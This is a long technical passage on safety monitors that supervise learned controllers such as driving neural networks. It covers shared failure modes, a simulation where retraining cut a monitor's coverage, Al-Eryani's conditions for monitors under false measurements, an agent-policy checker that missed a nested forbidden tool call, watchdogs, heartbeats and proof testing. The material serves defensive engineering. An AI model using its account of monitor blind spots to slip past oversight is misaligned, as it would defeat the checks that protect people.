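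- They may have learned from the same data. If the recordings contain many cars that follow too closely, the network may learn to do the same, and an out-of-distribution detector trained on those recordings would treat it as normal. A failure predictor that reads the network's internal features has a similar weakness, because an object that the network overlooks may leave no trace in them.
- Their designers may have made the same assumption, for instance that the road is dry and the brakes work at full strength.
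- Some situations are hard for both, even with different sensors and different designers. A pedestrian behind a parked van is invisible to a camera and to a laser scanner.

In the case of the pedestrian labelled as a statue, the monitor depended especially closely on the network, because it used the network's label to decide whether its rule applied.

Cheap code from language models may add another source of shared failures. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started to experiment again with writing many versions of one program, and attributes the earlier lack of interest largely to cost. If one language model writes the software for both the controller and the monitor, both programs may well contain the same misunderstandings.

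A shared assumption can disable a monitor that has its own measurements, as a fuel emergency in February 2005 showed. An Airbus A340 was flying from Hong Kong to London when two of its four engines stopped because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers were responsible for pumping fuel between the tanks, and the one that the system judged healthier was meant to send the commands. Both had known faults, and the one judged healthier could not send anything, so its correct commands never reached the pumps.

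Another component measured the fuel levels independently and generated a warning when they were low. But the computer that issued cockpit warnings ignored it unless both pumping computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms, because a working pumping computer had more sensor data and could assess the fuel better. Mistakenly treating a pumping computer as healthy therefore both stopped the pumping and suppressed the warning. The crew landed safely at Amsterdam. Littlewood and Rushby think that a monitor for the distribution of fuel among the tanks would have been better than one for low fuel, because it could have raised an alert early in the flight.

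### A simulated car whose monitor became less effective

*Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) tested whether further training of a controller can reduce a monitor's coverage, using the open-source driving simulator CARLA. The controller was a single neural network that handled everything from perception to steering and braking. The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards, and saved it at five stages.

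The monitor stayed the same throughout and had no learned parts. It located obstacles with lidar, a laser scanner that the controller did not use. It compared two successive scans to estimate how fast the car was approaching an obstacle, and triggered emergency braking when the braking distance required it.

The researchers chose 150 starting points in a simulated town and gave each a random route through 15 other points. They combined these routes with four traffic settings and four sets of random events, which made 2,400 scenarios. The default setting had 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles, and the others doubled the pedestrians, the vehicles or both.

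Each version of the controller first drove every scenario without the monitor until it arrived or crashed. The researchers then replayed the same drive with the monitor on, but let it brake only in the last two seconds before the crash, because an earlier false alarm might have slowed the car so that it never met the hazard. Coverage was the share of the controller's crashes that the monitor prevented.

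These are the results in the default setting:

| Training stage | Crashes per km without monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 76% | 0.228 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 69% | 0.205 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 72% | 0.151 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |

From the second stage to the fifth, the controller's own crash rate fell by 42%, but coverage fell from 76% to 57%, and the car with its monitor crashed slightly more often than before. In the default setting, this rise is too small to prove much, because Terrosi and colleagues calculated the last column from figures rounded to two decimal places, and the rounding alone could account for the rise. With more pedestrians or vehicles, though, the crash rate with the monitor rose by 14% to 18%, which rounding can't explain.

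Averaged over the four settings, the crash rate with the monitor rose from 0.154 to 0.174 per kilometre. A prediction based on the coverage measured at the second stage would have been 0.107 at the fifth, 39% below the true rate.

The choice of version also depends on the monitor. The fifth version was the safest in every setting without the monitor, but the second was the safest with it. A company that compared the versions without the monitor, then released the best one with it, would have chosen the less safe car.

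Terrosi and colleagues' explanation is that the controller learned to handle many situations that the monitor could also have handled, so a larger share of the remaining hazards were hard for the monitor. For total crashes to rise, training must also have added some of these hard hazards. The published results do not break down the crashes by type, so they do not show which hazards became more common.

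The researchers say the study proves that the effect exists but does not show how common it is in real vehicles. Their car was far more dangerous than any real product. Without the monitor, even the best version crashed about once every 3.4 kilometres, which gave them enough crashes to count. They trained the controller only once, so another training run might have produced a different pattern, and they give no confidence intervals.

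The simulation also left out accidents that the monitor might cause, such as a rear-end collision after needless braking. A controller that learned bold but safe manoeuvres might provoke more of these accidents. The researchers ask whether coverage would fall further if developers used the monitor's alerts to train the controller. That seems plausible, because the controller would learn to avoid the situations that the monitor detects but get no such signal about the ones the monitor misses.

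Retraining the network does not affect the proof that a simple monitor follows its rule, but it may change the monitor's coverage. Terrosi and colleagues therefore conclude that engineers have to assess the controller and monitor together after every update.

Measuring a monitor's coverage on the hazards its own controller creates takes a lot of driving. If the controller creates one hazard every 1,000 kilometres and the monitor misses 1% of them, engineers would need about 1,000 hazards, or a million kilometres, to observe ten misses. If the monitor's coverage did not depend on the controller, they could measure it once on staged hazards and then drive only far enough to estimate how often each new version of the controller creates a hazard.

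### Monitors that are possibly perfect

The mix of hazards wouldn't matter if the monitor detected all of them. Littlewood and Rushby turned this idea into a method for assessing pairs of safety systems. The method came from work on Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim it has no faults. Its target failure rate was no more than one in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and does much less, so engineers might plausibly claim that its design has no faults.

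Littlewood and Rushby call a system perfect if it will never fail in a way that matters for safety, however long it operates. They exclude failures caused by hardware wearing out or breaking, because engineers understand those better. A system is possibly perfect if there is a credible case that it is perfect but no certainty, so assessors give it a probability of imperfection.

A monitor with a 1% failure rate misses about one demand in 100, whereas a monitor with a 1% probability of imperfection will most likely never miss a demand. There is one chance in 100 that it contains a fault that would make it miss some.

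Let A be the complex system, with a probability p_A of failing on a demand, and let B be the simple one, with a probability p_B of being imperfect. An accident requires both to fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. Therefore

P(A fails and B fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect).

B's design is either perfect or not, and this does not change from one demand to the next. If p_A and p_B are known, a failure of A on today's demand gives no information about B's perfection. The two events are independent, so

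P(A fails and B is imperfect) = p_A × p_B.

This multiplication is valid even if some demands are much harder than others. It needs no covariance term because it pessimistically assumes that B, if imperfect, fails on every demand where A fails.

In practice, assessors have to estimate both probabilities, and one discovery can change both estimates. If A fails a test because its developers misunderstood a requirement, B may contain the same misunderstanding. Littlewood and Rushby put such shared causes into a probability C and assume that both systems are certain to fail if one exists. The limit then becomes

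P(both fail) ≤ C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B.

In their example, C is 1 in 100,000, p_A is 1 in 1,000 and p_B is 1 in 100. p_A × p_B is also 1 in 100,000, so the chance that both systems fail on a demand is at most about 2 in 100,000. Half of that limit comes from shared causes. Improving both p_A and p_B to 1 in 10,000 would reduce their product to 1 in 100 million, but the limit would still be slightly above 1 in 100,000.

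For a controller with a monitor, they derive a similar limit:

accident rate ≤ M + F × p_B.

M is the rate of accidents caused by faults in anything the controller and monitor share, such as a sensor, and F is the rate of the controller's other dangerous failures. If a neural network creates one hazard every 1,000 hours, the monitor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, and shared faults cause one accident every 100,000 hours, the limit is 1.1 accidents per 100,000 hours. Retraining the network changes F, but engineers don't need to know which kinds of hazard the new version creates. A possibly perfect monitor would therefore avoid the problem that Terrosi and colleagues found, except for hazards that involve shared parts.

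The claim of perfection covers only whether the monitor follows its rule, not how well the rule corresponds to actual danger. In May 1997, a monitor on American Airlines flight 903, an Airbus A300, was programmed to treat any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as implausible and therefore as a sign of a failed data link. The aircraft was in a series of stalls and was actually rolling that fast. The monitor worked as specified and triggered a reset, which blanked the pilots' main instrument displays while they were trying to recover.

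Littlewood and Rushby say that assessors should measure a rule's fit with real events as a reliability, because the fit varies from one demand to the next. Even a braking monitor with perfect software can miss a pedestrian whom the radar does not detect.

Developers can hardly claim that a learned monitor is perfect, even in the narrow sense. Littlewood and Rushby expect the evidence for perfection to include a formal specification of the safety properties, a proof that the software meets it, and tests with no failures. One failure in the final tests refutes the claim, and the developers must then replace the whole monitor. The learned robot monitors described earlier missed many failures in tests, so their probability of imperfection is 1. The limit then becomes M + F, the same as without a monitor.

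Even if a learned monitor passed every test, engineers could not prove its software correct, because nobody has a complete formal description of what a pedestrian looks like in a camera image. Retraining it would also produce a new monitor with no test record. A learned monitor may still prevent many accidents, but engineers can only establish how many by measuring its coverage when paired with the controller it supervises.

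### When the measurements may be false

No measured failure rate, including M, applies when an attacker controls some of the measurements. Al-Eryani examines the more basic question of whether the monitor's measurements contain enough information to apply its switching rule when some of them may be false.

Suppose several sensors measure the same distance. If two sensors report 30 and 60 metres and one of them may be false, the monitor can't determine which is right. With a third sensor, the two correct ones agree and outvote the false one. To tolerate q false sensors, the monitor needs 2q + 1, so that at least one remains after any 2q are removed. With only 2q sensors, q false ones could agree on a wrong distance, and the monitor couldn't distinguish them from the q correct ones. With one more correct sensor, q + 1 sensors contradict the wrong distance. At most q can be false, so the monitor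 can rule that distance out.

Al-Eryani extends this to systems in which the sensors measure different things and the monitor combines their readings over time, using a model of the system. The proof covers a monitor that lets the learned controller run until the quantity that matters for safety crosses an alert level. Such a monitor can guarantee safety, whatever the controller does, if and only if, after any 2q measurements are removed, the rest still determine that quantity.

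The proof applies to a linear model without noise or delay, in which the same measurements stay false throughout. The "only if" part also requires that the controller can steer the system into the states that the monitor can't distinguish. If the controller physically can't do this, the system may be safe even though the condition fails.

When the condition fails, a safe state and an unsafe one can produce the same measurements. No detector can then tell the two apart from those measurements, however much computing power it has. A monitor that assumes the safe state will be silent in both cases, so its silence is no evidence against the unsafe state.

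The monitor can still protect the system if it always acts on the most dangerous state that fits the measurements. Its silence then does imply safety, as long as the true state is among those it considers. The disadvantage is that it may interrupt the controller constantly. Al-Eryani calculates when this can be avoided if the measurements also contain noise of limited size v:

γ ≥ 2v / (τ − τ₀).

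Here τ is the alert level, and τ₀ is the level up to which the controller should be free to run. γ describes how strongly the measurements respond to a change in the safety-relevant quantity after removing the 2q measurements whose loss would weaken that response most. In the simplest case, where there is a single trusted distance reading with γ = 1 and an error of up to half a metre, the two levels must be at least a metre apart.

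The condition suggests that engineers can improve a design by restricting the monitor to what matters for safety. On a simulated mobile network with six cells, a monitor that had to determine the load of every cell could tolerate one false measurement, while a monitor that needed only the total load could tolerate three.

They can also add measurements that nobody outside the system can alter. The same network had six measurements based on reports from phones, plus counters inside the base stations. With two counters, the monitor could tolerate one false phone-based measurement. With three, it could tolerate all six being false, because the counters alone determined the state. These numbers come from one small network, and Al-Eryani cautions against applying them to others.

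Engineers can also overestimate how many false measurements a monitor tolerates. When Al-Eryani estimated the network model from simulated data, an error of about 0.14% raised the calculated tolerance from one false measurement to three, while γ barely changed. The estimated model seemed to contain information that noise would hide in practice. Engineers should therefore require γ to exceed a stated minimum before they count a measurement as tolerable.

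The result also applies to monitors that judge learned agents (such as programs that manage a network together) only by their messages. Such a monitor has no independent measurement, so it can't guarantee safety if even one of its inputs may be false. Al-Eryani tested one that scored five agents by how well their messages agreed. When one agent was wrong, its trust score fell from 1.00 to 0.02. When the agents drew correct conclusions from false measurements, no score fell below 0.48, even though the system had left its safe region.

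## Self-checks that turn a dead monitor into an alarm

Extra sensors can expose a false measurement, but they don't help if the monitor has lost power or its alert can't reach the brakes. Designers can reveal those failures by having the monitor continuously signal that the system is safe and treating loss of that signal as danger. In the basic Simplex arrangement, the neural network stays in control until an alert arrives, so it keeps control if the alert wire is cut. If the network needs a constant permission signal from the monitor, cutting the wire switches control to the fallback. By contrast, losing the ground signal silenced the take-off warning on the Spanair aircraft.

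The permission signal shows only that the parts needed to produce it are working. Self-checks therefore differ in how much of the chain from sensor to brakes they cover.

### Circuits that release when the power fails

The simplest device uses no software. In many lifts, a spring presses the brake on and an electromagnet holds it off, so a power cut stops the lift. Engineers could connect the braking monitor to a relay on the same principle, so that the network's commands reach the car only while the monitor sends current through the relay's coil. If the monitor lost power or the cable to the relay broke, a spring would open the contacts and the fallback would brake the car. The fallback needs its own energy supply, because the fault that cut off the monitor might otherwise disable the brakes too.

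This circuit can't detect a program that stalls with its output on, since the current keeps flowing. It also fails if the relay's contacts fuse, or if damaged insulation lets current reach the coil from another wire. Engineers can catch a stall by having the program switch its output on and off rapidly, and adding a circuit that powers the coil only while the output alternates. A stalled program normally leaves its output constantly on or off, so the coil loses power.

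### Watchdog timers

A watchdog is a timer that software has to restart at regular intervals. The University of Manchester's *Watchdog* explains that the hardware forces a reset only if the software fails to report in time. A watchdog for a safety monitor should also trigger the fallback, because the monitor can't detect anything while it restarts. The CentOS Linux project notes that an external watchdog can respond even when the system has frozen.

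A watchdog's timeout uses up stopping distance. Suppose the braking monitor stalls just before it is due to raise an alert for a lorry 31 metres ahead, and the watchdog waits half a second before it triggers the brakes. The car covers 10 metres in that time and hits the lorry at about 45 km/h. Engineers can have the car start braking at 41 metres instead of 31, or cut the timeout to a twentieth of a second, in which the car travels only one metre.

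A watchdog protects only against the failure of the code that restarts it. According to *Toyota's killer firmware*, an article about Toyota's electronic throttle control, a routine that ran on every timer tick was enough to keep the watchdog from triggering, and a single task handled all of the throttle's fail-safes. A timer routine can keep running while other tasks on the same processor are dead.

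A better design has every task report separately and restarts the watchdog only when all the reports have arrived. Watching only the lowest-priority task is not enough, because it can keep running after a higher-priority one has stopped. AUTOSAR, a partnership that standardises software for cars, specifies "alive supervision", which counts how many times each supervised piece of software reports in a fixed period.

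A program stuck in a loop might also restart the watchdog thousands of times a second. A windowed watchdog therefore triggers if the restart comes too early as well as too late. Engineers can add a check that the program runs its steps in the right order, such as reading the radar, then estimating the distance, then applying the rule. These methods appear in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics. Analog Devices' *Improving Industrial Functional Safety Compliance with High Performance Supervisory Circuits* explains that engineers may claim each method detects only up to a set share of failures.

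A program can complete every step on time and still produce wrong results. High Integrity Systems, a supplier of embedded software, cautions that in some systems, knowing a task is still running is not enough to be sure that the system works correctly. For example, the braking monitor could apply its rule on time, but to a distance that the radar measured a minute ago.

### Heartbeats with sequence numbers and time stamps

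A heartbeat can reveal old data if it contains more than a signal that the monitor is running. Suppose the monitor sends the brake switch ten messages a second, each with a sequence number and the time of the latest radar measurement. A missing number means the connection lost a message. A repeated number suggests that some device along the way is resending an old message. If the radar freezes, the sequence numbers keep rising but the time stamp stops advancing.

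The time stamp must record when the reading was taken. If the monitor stamps each message when it sends it, a frozen radar reading will look current. The code that evaluates the danger should send the heartbeat, because a server like the one in the 2003 blackout could send heartbeats while its alarm program was stuck.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends setting explicit limits on the age of data and the lifetime of commands, and restricting the robot when either limit is exceeded. For a vehicle travelling at 20 metres per second, a 0.1-second limit on data age means that a stopped lorry can be at most 2 metres nearer than the monitor's figures show. The heartbeat does not detect data that are fresh but wrong. A radar covered in mud still reports an empty road, with the correct sequence number and time.

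### Built-in tests and comparisons

Built-in tests examine individual components. A processor may run a calculation with a known result, write a pattern to memory and read it back, or compare two sensors. Comparison is necessary when a faulty sensor appears to work correctly. *Simulation-based Safety Assessment of High-level Reliability Models* (2020) analyses a Thyssenkrupp power-steering unit whose sensors can drift and give wrong output in this way. The unit detects the drift by a vote among redundant sensors, but two drifted sensors outvote the good one.

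ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the vocabulary of the car-safety standard ISO 26262, gives a similar example with two temperature sensors. The system enters a safe state when their readings differ by 5 °C or more, but if both sensors fail in the same way, the difference stays below 5 °C and the system keeps running. Another example is two processors that run the same program in step and compare outputs at every cycle. This comparison misses a fault only if both processors fail in exactly the same way. When the program is a neural network, the comparison is good at detecting a damaged chip but can't detect a wrong answer from the network, because two healthy chips running the same network on the same image will make the same mistake, such as labeling a pedestrian as a statue.

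Testing components separately also doesn't test the connections between them. The radar, the processor and the brakes can all pass while a connector between them is loose.

### A known stimulus through the whole path

The most complete self-check creates an artificial demand and waits for the response. While the car is parked, a device in front of the radar could return the echo of a lorry 25 metres away. The check would pass if brake-line pressure rose within 0.3 seconds. Passing requires the radar, the distance estimate, the decision rule, the switch and the brakes to work together, so the check would find a loose connector that every component test had missed.

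The test still leaves gaps. A parked car doesn't need to brake, so the test has to supply a false speed of 20 metres per second, which leaves the real speed sensor untested. If engineers inject the echo electronically behind the antenna, the test can't detect mud in front of it. The test also shows only that the monitor responds to this echo, not that it would respond to a cyclist or a child.

On the road, the car can't brake hard just to test itself. Engineers could mark the stimulus as a test and block the command before it reaches the brakes, but then the check no longer covers the connection to the brakes. The marking also creates a new way to fail, because a software error might mark a real alert as a test and block the braking command.

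| Self-check | Broken links it finds | What it can't find |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit that releases on power loss | Lost power, cut cable | Stalled program with its output on, fused contacts |
| Watchdog | Stopped, stuck or badly timed program | Wrong results that arrive on time |
| Heartbeat with number and time stamp | Broken connection, repeated messages, frozen data | Fresh but wrong data |
| Built-in tests | Faults in the components tested | Faults between components, identical faults in compared parts |
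| Known stimulus through the whole path | Any break on the path that the stimulus takes | Dangers unlike the stimulus, faults that arise after the test |

### Diagnostic coverage and the latent-fault metric

Safety standards put numbers on how much self-checks find. Semiconductor Engineering's *ISO 26262* gives the definition of diagnostic coverage as the proportion of a hardware element's failure rate that the safety mechanisms detect or control. Schneider Electric gives the version in IEC 61508, which divides the rate of dangerous failures λ_D into a detected and an undetected part:

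λ_detected = DC × λ_D and λ_undetected = (1 − DC) × λ_D.

If a monitor has ten dangerous failures per million hours and its self-checks detect nine, its diagnostic coverage (DC) is 90%, and one failure per million hours stays hidden. Diagnostic coverage differs from coverage, the share of demands on which the monitor prevents harm, so a monitor with 99% diagnostic coverage can still miss half of all pedestrians.

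Diagnostic coverage makes a monitor's silence more informative. The earlier monitor had a 1% miss rate and a 5% chance of being dead. If self-checks immediately caught 90% of the failures that leave it dead, the chance of danger after a silent hour would fall from 0.061% to about 0.015%, assuming the car stops relying on the monitor as soon as a check fails.

Risknowlogy's *Proof Test or Diagnostic Test* lists four conditions a check must meet to count towards the figure: it has to run automatically, run frequently, trigger an automatic response, and detect failures that matter to the safety function. A test of a transmitter's display fails the last condition, because the safety function works without the display. An automatic test that runs once a month is too infrequent, so it counts as a proof test.

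ISO 26262 also has a measure for faults that are harmless until something else fails. A dead braking monitor is one, since nothing happens until the neural network makes a mistake. The standard calls such a fault latent if no safety mechanism detects it and the driver doesn't notice it within a set time. The latent-fault metric is

LFM = 1 − λ_latent / (λ − λ_single),

where λ is the rate of all safety-related hardware faults and λ_single is the rate of those that can cause danger by themselves. A separate single-point fault metric covers the latter. The targets depend on the Automotive Safety Integrity Level, which runs from A to D, with D the most demanding. Texas Instruments (2020) lists these:

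| Safety level | Single-point fault metric | Latent-fault metric |
|---|---|---|
| B | At least 90% | At least 60% |
| C | At least 97% | At least 80% |
| D | At least 99% | At least 90% |

Texas Instruments (2021) estimates that the TCAN1167-Q1, an automotive chip, has about 17.9 lasting, safety-related faults per billion hours. About 3.1 of those are dangerous by themselves, and about 1.4 of the other 14.8 stay latent, which gives a latent-fault metric of 90.37%. That meets the target for level D, but the chip's single-point metric of 80.75% is below even the target for level B. The targets apply to the complete safety function, so a carmaker can make up the difference with checks outside the chip.

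Engineers inject two faults to test whether a safety mechanism's own failure would stay hidden. Siemens describes using one fault to activate the mechanism and the other to damage it. If no secondary mechanism catches the combination, it counts as latent.

These calculations cover only random hardware failures. Texas Instruments notes that both standards exclude systematic faults, which come from mistakes in design, development or manufacturing. The missing AOA DISAGREE message on the 737 MAX was a systematic fault, and so is a learned monitor's inability to recognise cyclists. A latent-fault metric of 90% therefore doesn't mean the self-checks would find 90% of the reasons for a missed alert.

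### How long a silence can last before it is suspicious

If a live monitor gives a false alarm in 1% of hours, 100 silent hours raise the chance that a monitor is dead from 5% to almost 13%, as calculated earlier. After 300 silent hours, the chance is about 52%, because out of 1,000 such monitors, all 50 dead ones stay silent for 300 harmless hours, but only about 47 of the 950 live ones do.

In general, if q is the chance that the monitor was dead at the start and f is a live monitor's false-alarm rate per hour, then after n silent hours

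P(dead | silence) = q / (q + (1 − q)(1 − f)^n).

With q at 5% and f at 1%, (1 − f)^300 is 0.049, and the formula gives 52%. At lower false-alarm rates, the same silence reveals much less:

| False-alarm rate of a live monitor | Chance it is dead after 300 silent hours | Silent hours until the chance reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of hours | 52% | About 290 |
| 0.1% of hours | 6.6% | About 2,900 |
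| 0.01% of hours | 5.1% | About 29,000 |

Someone who drives an hour a day would take about 80 years to reach 29,000 hours. When designers tune a monitor to give almost no false alarms, as users want, they also remove the evidence that it is still running.

The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- The starting probability is right. If the chance of a dead monitor was 0.1% rather than 5%, 300 silent hours raise it only to 2%.
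- False alarms occur independently and at a constant rate. If a metal bridge on the driver's commute causes all of them, 300 quiet hours on other roads mean very little.
- The monitor was either dead throughout or alive throughout. If it could also die during the 300 hours, the chance that it is dead at the end is higher.
- A dead monitor is completely silent. One that has lost its camera may still raise false alarms from its radar.
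- There were no real dangers. If 1% of hours also contained a danger and a live monitor caught 99% of those, it would alert in about 2% of hours. The same silence would then mean a 95.5% chance that it was dead.

Engineers can recover some of this evidence without making the car brake needlessly by recording near-alerts, such as every time an obstacle comes within 1.5 times the alert distance. If near-alerts normally occur in 1% of hours, 300 hours without one are as suspicious as 300 hours without a false alarm in the original example. But near-alerts only test the chain as far as the decision rule, so they wouldn't reveal a broken wire to the brakes.

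### Known answers for learned monitors

A heartbeat shows that a learned monitor's code is running, but not that its score is still meaningful. If a software update swaps the red and blue channels of the camera images, the network still computes a score for every frame, on time and with a fresh time stamp, even though it was never trained on such images. Engineers can test for this by running stored images with known answers through the same software as the live ones. They need at least one image that should trigger an alert and one that shouldn't, because a score stuck at zero would pass a test that used only an empty road.

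*SANAI* (2026) tests a checker that detects changes in a neural network's weights, the numbers it learned in training, which attackers can corrupt by flipping bits in memory. The researchers embedded a code in the weights so that the hardware could detect such changes. The checker raised no false flags on 100 images with intact weights, but a checker that could never raise a flag would have produced the same result. The researchers therefore also ran it with weights that lacked the code, and it raised the flag on all 100 images. They also injected 70,192 faults into each of two designs to measure how detection varied with the position of the flipped bit.

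*Periodic Online Testing for Sparse Systolic Tensor Arrays* (2025) tests the arithmetic of a chip that runs neural networks. The chip loads a network's weights in small portions. After each load, it processes four test inputs in consecutive clock cycles, which takes four billionths of a second at 1 GHz. A correct response indicates with very high certainty that no fault will affect the results for that portion. The chip may still contain faults that would affect results with other weights, so it has to repeat the test after the next load. The researchers measured how much the tests lengthened the running time of three well-known image-recognition networks.

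*Michscan* (2025) checks a network without access to its internals. It applies a fixed test input, records the chip's power consumption and compares the recordings with a reference made before the network went into use. A statistical test then determines whether the difference is larger than chance would explain. Recording only a single layer of the network saves computing time and memory but might miss a change in a later layer.

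These methods can reveal that a network no longer computes what its engineers installed, but not whether the installed network recognises danger. The network that labelled a pedestrian a statue could have had intact weights, correct arithmetic and normal power consumption.

Engineers can also track the distribution of the monitor's scores during ordinary driving. A dirty lens or a changed image format may shift the average, and a frozen camera may produce the same score repeatedly. But ordinary driving contains few dangers, so a monitor can stop responding to them while the distribution hardly changes. Suppose ten frames in 10,000 show a pedestrian, and their scores fall from 6 to 2, the same as for an empty road. The average of all 10,000 falls by only 0.004. If scores normally vary by about 0.5 from frame to frame, chance alone moves the average by about 0.005, even if the frames are independent.

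The opposite problem occurs when the car moves to a new city. The monitor's scores may shift because the streets look different, even though it detects pedestrians as well as before. A shift is a reason to test the monitor on examples of danger, but it doesn't prove that the monitor has failed.

Retraining makes known answers harder to maintain, because a new network may give different scores for good reasons. If engineers record its scores as the new correct answers, the test will pass even if the network has become worse at detecting pedestrians. They need to base the answers on what the images show, and they should keep the test images out of the training data, since a network may learn to recognise those images without getting better at similar ones.

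### What self-checks cost

Treating lost signals as danger makes the system stop when nothing is wrong. If the monitor sends ten heartbeats a second and the connection loses one message in 10,000 at random, a car that brakes after one missing heartbeat will stop needlessly 3.6 times an hour. If it waits for three missing heartbeats in a row, it will stop needlessly only about once in 28 million hours. The real rate would be higher, because interference often destroys several messages in a row. Waiting for two more heartbeats also delays braking by 0.2 seconds, during which a car moving at 20 metres per second travels 4 metres.

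*Implementing Robust Watchdog Timers for Embedded Systems* (In Compliance Magazine) describes watchdog designs that count timing errors and let the system continue after minor ones. The count can also reveal a task that is chronically late. Tolerating more errors avoids needless resets, but a failing monitor can then go unnoticed for longer.

The response to a failed check can also be dangerous. If a loose connector makes a car brake hard on a motorway, the braking may cause a collision that the dead monitor would not have caused. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* suggests less abrupt responses, such as reducing speed, retreating under control or putting down a load. These take longer and need more of the system to be working, so a robot that has lost its sensors may be unable to perform them.

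Self-checks can fail silently too. A watchdog that can no longer force a reset looks the same as one that has never needed to. Microchip's *WDT Windowed Test* therefore checks that the watchdog resets the system when the software restarts the watchdog's timer at the wrong time or not at all. Each such test adds parts that can break. The reset also interrupts the monitor, so engineers would normally run the test before the car sets off.

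A self-check may also be easier for the monitor to handle than a real violation. One of Liao's cases involved Invariant, a tool that checks the actions of AI agents against a policy. It detected a forbidden tool call nested inside a message, but the framework had labelled only the outer message "pending", so the software discarded the violation as no longer relevant. A test that placed the forbidden call in the outer message would probably have passed every time.

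## Periodic tests for hidden failures

Faults that self-checks miss stay hidden until a real hazard or a proof test, such as the mechanic's yearly drive at a foam obstacle, reveals them. Engineers in the chemical and oil industries plan such tests for equipment that stays idle until something goes wrong, such as a valve that closes a pipeline when the pressure rises too high. Under IEC 61511, the international standard for this equipment, the purpose of the test is to reveal faults so that a repair can restore the system to an "as new" condition or as close to it as practical (quoted in Green and Bell, 2017, *Proof Testing*).

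### Half the failure rate times the test interval

Suppose a monitor's hidden failures occur at random at a constant rate λ, and a mechanic tests it every T hours. The monitor works just after a test. The chance that it is dead t hours later is 1 − e^(−λt), which is almost the same as λt while λt is below about 0.1. The chance therefore climbs in a nearly straight line from zero to λT, and falls back to zero when the mechanic tests the monitor and repairs any fault. The average is half the peak:

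average probability of being dead ≈ λT/2.

The formula also follows from how long a fault stays hidden. On average, a fault occurs halfway between two tests and stays hidden for T/2 hours until the next test finds it.

With 2 hidden failures per million hours and a yearly test, T is 8,760 hours and the average probability that the monitor has failed unnoticed is 0.000002 × 8,760 / 2, or about 0.9%. The probability rises to almost 1.8% just before each test. T includes the hours when the car is parked, because a connector can still corrode then.

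This is q, the chance that the monitor is dead, which was assumed to be 5% in earlier calculations. With a miss rate of 1%, a q of 5% makes danger after silence about six times as likely as it would be with a monitor known to be working. A q of 0.9% makes it about 1.9 times as likely.

Process engineers call λT/2 the average probability of failure on demand and use it to sort protective functions into safety integrity levels. Level 2 requires a value between 0.1% and 1%, so the monitor just qualifies. If the mechanic tested it every two years, the value would double and the monitor would drop to level 1 with the same equipment.

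If a pipeline valve has to close once in ten years and has a 0.9% chance of failing when needed, multiplying the demand rate by that chance gives one accident in about 1,100 years. This calculation works only if demands are much rarer than tests. A rule of thumb in *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, is that the demand rate times the test interval should be far below 1.

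A car can easily break this rule. If the braking monitor faces a demand every 100 driving hours and the car drives 500 hours a year, the monitor faces five demands between yearly tests. The yearly test would find only about one in five hidden failures before a demand occurs. Finding most of them in time would require a test every few driving hours, which is practical only if the car runs it automatically.

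### Tests that cannot find every fault

The formula assumes a perfect test. According to Rausand and Lundteigen's *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, this means that the test conditions match those of a real demand, the test reveals every hidden failure and causes no new ones, and repairs make the equipment as good as new. They consider these assumptions unrealistic, though sometimes close enough. The first assumption fails, for example, when a monitor that must detect a lorry in the rain at night is tested with a foam obstacle in a dry yard at noon.

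HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* gives several reasons why tests miss faults. Testing an explosion-suppression canister by firing it would destroy it. Technicians can't test some parts in the usual way while the plant is running, and testing others would expose workers to toxic or pressurised material. A test can also miss a fault in equipment that has a backup. If either of two radars can trigger the brakes, the car will stop for the foam obstacle even when one radar is dead, so the mechanic has to test each radar with the other switched off.

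Let c be the share of the hidden-failure rate that the test can find. Engineers call this proof test coverage, and it is different from the monitor's coverage of demands. Faults that the test can't find accumulate until someone replaces or completely overhauls the monitor after L hours. The average probability of being dead becomes

cλT/2 + (1 − c)λL/2.

If the yearly test finds 70% of faults and the monitor serves for 15 years, the first term is 0.61% and the second is 3.94%, for a total of about 4.6%. This is five times the figure for a perfect test, and most of it comes from faults that the yearly test cannot find. The chance that the monitor is not working also grows with age. Just after passing its fourteenth yearly test, a monitor still has about a 7% chance of not working.

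Testing more often hardly helps, as the table shows.

| Test and service life | Average probability of being dead |
|---|---|
| Yearly test finds 70% of faults, 15 years of service | 4.6% |
| Same test every month | 4.0% |
| Yearly test finds 90% of faults | 2.1% |
| Yearly test finds 70%, complete overhaul every five years | 1.9% |
| Yearly test finds every fault | 0.9% |

Engineers sometimes choose an incomplete test because the complete one is expensive or risky. Fully closing a shutdown valve stops the plant, and restarting the plant is hazardous. In a partial stroke test, a technician or an automatic device closes the valve perhaps 15% of the way, which is enough to show whether it is stuck but too little to disturb the flow. HSE gives the example of a hypothetical valve with 0.016 hidden failures a year, in a plant that shuts down for full tests every four years. The valve's average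 probability of failure is 3.2%. A partial test every three months finds a stuck valve or a failed solenoid and cuts the figure to 1.5%. Even an hourly partial test could not bring it below 1.4%, because only the full test finds the other faults.

A light touch of the brakes at the start of each journey would be a partial test for the car. It would show that the brakes respond, but not that they can stop the car in 25 metres. Carmakers would also have to decide what to use the test for. According to Rausand and Lundteigen, companies introduce partial tests either to improve safety or to save money by doing full tests less often. In the second case, the average probability of failure does not change.

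The failure rate in these formulas is an estimate that test records can correct. In an example from Green and Bell, technicians found 52 failures among 750 identical devices over ten years. Of these, 14 were dangerous, so the dangerous failure rate was about 0.2 per million hours. This calculation requires technicians to record each device's condition before anyone works on it. If a mechanic wipes mud off the radar and then runs the test, the monitor passes and the record omits a fault that could have caused a crash.

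### Setting the interval from the wanted availability

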